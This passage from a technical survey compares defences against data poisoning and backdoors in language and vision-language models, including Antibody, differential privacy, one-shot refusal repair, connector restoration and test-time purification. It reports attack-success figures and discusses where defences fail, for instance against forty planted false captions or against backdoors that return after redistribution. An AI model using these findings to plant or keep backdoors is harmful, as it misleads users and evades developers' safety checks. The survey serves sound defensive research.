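| Model | Harm score, ordinary fine-tuning | Harm score, Antibody | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
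| Llama-2-7B | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 14.5% | 0.6% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

The preparation and the weights both reduced the harm score. For Llama, flattening the loss lowered it from 23.9% to 13.0%, adding the weights lowered it to 4.4%, and training the model to keep refusing lowered it to 1.2%. The defence worked less well on general instructions, where the model trained for 100 epochs. The harm score fell only from 39.5% to 24.2%, and judges preferred the model's answers to a reference 58.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

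Antibody provides direct evidence that a defence can reduce memorisation of harmful examples. During ordinary fine-tuning, the loss fell on both harmless and harmful examples. When Antibody weighted the training examples, the loss still fell on the harmless ones but stayed high on the harmful ones, so the model did not come close to memorising the harmful answers.

The harmful examples in these experiments were not designed to evade the weighting, and the planted behaviour had no trigger. The method should also resist a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers, because the model would initially tend to refuse those examples too. But it would not protect against a false caption. Safety training does not teach a model to refuse to caption portraits, so the agency's forty pairs would get about the same weight as the examples around them, reduced only by how improbable the false name was.

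Robust instruction tuning for VLMs targets answers that are too stable. In one version, the model trains on each picture and a copy with small changes that do not affect its meaning. A planted answer tends to stay the same for both, so the training adds a penalty that pushes the two outputs apart and keeps the model from becoming too certain. This makes sense for a backdoor that always produces one phrase, but less so for names, because a correct name should also stay the same after a small change to the photograph.

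### Fewer epochs and differential privacy

Training for fewer epochs reduces memorisation with less loss of performance than any other method. Stopping once the model no longer gets better at predicting new text loses no performance, but larger models often memorise a lot before that point. Preventing this means stopping earlier and losing some performance.

Longer training can also make a defence fail. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the number of epochs from 10 to 100, the harm score rose sharply with Booster, an earlier defence, but stayed below 10% with Antibody. But a developer can't train for less than one epoch, and one was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoors and for Shadowcast to work. Cutting the number of epochs therefore protects better against a model reciting medical records than against a planted trigger or name.

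Differential privacy limits the effect of each example by design. In the usual method, the training software computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B examples in a batch, shrinks any that is longer than a fixed length C, and adds random noise to the sum:

update direction = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

A surprising example normally affects the model update more than other examples do. If the clipping threshold C is 1 and a planted caption has a gradient of length 10, clipping reduces the caption's effect to a tenth. Added noise, proportional to C, then hides whether the caption was in the batch.

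Together, clipping and noise give a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models, such as all those that misname the politician. Then

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where ε measures how much one example can matter and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose training without any planted captions would produce a model that misnames the politician 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and ignoring δ, adding one planted caption can raise this to at most 2.7%.

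The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker plants more examples, because ε becomes kε for k examples. With forty captions and ε = 1, the factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound rules out nothing. Even with a much stricter ε of 0.1, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the bound allows a 55% chance of a poisoned model. The actual risk may be far lower than the bound, but clipping doesn't prevent forty gradients that push towards the same name from adding up.

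Differential privacy therefore protects a secret that appears once in the data better than it blocks a falsehood that appears forty times. In the decoy experiments, it stopped models from writing out the targeted secret.

Differentially private training reduces accuracy because clipping and noise affect clean examples too. Accuracy should fall most on rare examples, such as the only three photographs of a councillor, because the method cannot distinguish them from planted falsehoods. Computing a separate gradient for every example can also take considerably more memory and time than computing one for the whole batch.

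### Repairing the weights

A developer who discovers the poison after training, perhaps with the Microsoft scanner, may not need to start again. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired text-only models by fine-tuning them for ten epochs on a single example, in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the model declines. They chose it from 256 candidates with an algorithm designed to find examples that restore the original model's response to harmful requests without changing its answers on ordinary tasks.

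In their backdoor test, the fine-tuning data contained 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 without. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered when the trigger was present.

| Model | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 23.6% | 82.4% | 18.2% |
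| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.1% | 92.7% | 10.6% |

The repair left each model slightly safer than it was originally. The figures for Mistral and Qwen are higher because those models answered harmful requests more often to begin with. When the researchers repaired models they had fine-tuned on three ordinary tasks, task scores fell by no more than 0.3 points. Repairing Llama 2 took a little over a minute on one graphics card.

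Zhang and colleagues explain this by the directions of the gradient updates. The updates that make a model safer lie in a few directions, and the main ones point almost exactly opposite to the updates from harmful examples, so training on one refusal is enough to push the model back along the same line.

If that is right, the repair probably restores the model's general readiness to refuse, which then overrides the trigger, rather than erasing the planted examples. A single refusal contains no information about the trigger or the 100 answers that went with it. With Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, the repair had no such general tendency to draw on, and about 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor without removing it. A refusal about security checks wouldn't help the agency either. It would have to train on correctly captioned photographs of the politician, so it would need to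 know whose name was wrong.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend VLMs by repairing the connector between the image encoder and the language model. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, they found that small changes to the weights affect a backdoored connector much more than a clean one. Their method finds the output channels in each layer of the connector that are most sensitive to such changes and resets their weights to the pretrained values. This reduced attack success to nearly zero on several tasks, preserved normal performance and added no computation when the model was in use.

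Resetting weights comes closer to deleting a memory than any refusal does, because it undoes the changes fine-tuning made to them. The result agrees with the earlier finding that removing one direction of change from LLaVA's connector disabled a backdoor. But the repair works only if the developer has a trustworthy copy of the original connector and the poison is stored in the connector. ImgTrojan worked far better through the middle layers of the language model, which this repair doesn't change.

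### Correcting the model while it is in use

Some defences leave the poisoned weights unchanged and act on each request. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* compares BYE with ZIP, which purifies every picture a user submits. For LLaVA on Flickr30k, ZIP cut attack success from 82.8% to 6.6%, but it also lowered the caption score from 71.0 to 36.9. On ScienceQA, ZIP lowered accuracy by almost 12 points, and attack success was still 66.5%.

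*SRD* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) loses less quality. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that perturbs a captioning model's input, and rewards the agent when the caption is fluent and keeps its meaning. The agent doesn't need to know the trigger. Attack success fell to 3.6% for TrojVLM, a backdoor with a local trigger, and to 5.6% for Shadowcast, while the average caption score on clean pictures dropped by less than 15%.

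The Shadowcast figure is surprising because users in the original attack submit ordinary photographs, which contain no hidden change for a perturbation to destroy. Xu and colleagues classify Shadowcast as a "global" backdoor, which suggests they treated an alteration of the whole picture as the trigger. If so, their result doesn't apply to the original attack. If they did use ordinary photographs, the perturbation may have made the captions too vague to name anyone, which would also count as a successful defence.

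*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* instead proposes CleanSight, which counteracts the abnormal shift in the model's attention caused by a visual trigger. It needs no retraining, so it suits someone who has downloaded a finished model. Like BYE, though, it depends on the poison disturbing the model's attention, and a memorised false name for a familiar face may not do that.

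### Preventing a memory or blocking it

A defence can lower attack success even if the model still remembers the poisoned examples. A developer who still has those examples can check by measuring the model's loss on them, as Nguyen and colleagues did for harmful examples. If the loss is still much lower than in a model that never trained on them, the defence has blocked the memory without removing it. The table shows which of the defences above remove the memory and which only block it, based partly on inference from how they work.

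| Defence | Evidence from | What happens to the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | text | weaker, if the poison repeats itself |
| Quality selection | text | never forms for the examples removed |
| Believe Your Eyes | pictures with text | never forms for the examples removed |
| *BYORn* | pictures with text | never forms where it replaces the answer |
| *Antibody* | text | forms weakly or not at all |
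| Differential privacy | text | weaker for each example, but adds up over many |
| Repair with one refusal | text | probably remains, overridden by refusal |
| Restoring connector channels | pictures with text | removed from the connector only |
| *SRD* and CleanSight | pictures with text | remains |

RejectShield may work by reducing memorisation or by increasing refusals, so it is hard to place in this table. The other defences have each been tested on either text-only models or VLMs, and a method that works on one may fail on the other. Antibody's weights should carry over to a VLM that answers dangerous questions about pictures, but BYE and CleanSight need visual tokens, so they have no direct equivalent for text.

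A memory that is only blocked remains a risk when the model is given to someone else. If the agency relies on CleanSight and later gives its model to a partner who runs it on standard software, the backdoor works again. A repair that only restores refusals stays in the weights, but further fine-tuning could undo it, just as training on Murakami's novels restored Llama's recall of books that its assistant training had suppressed.
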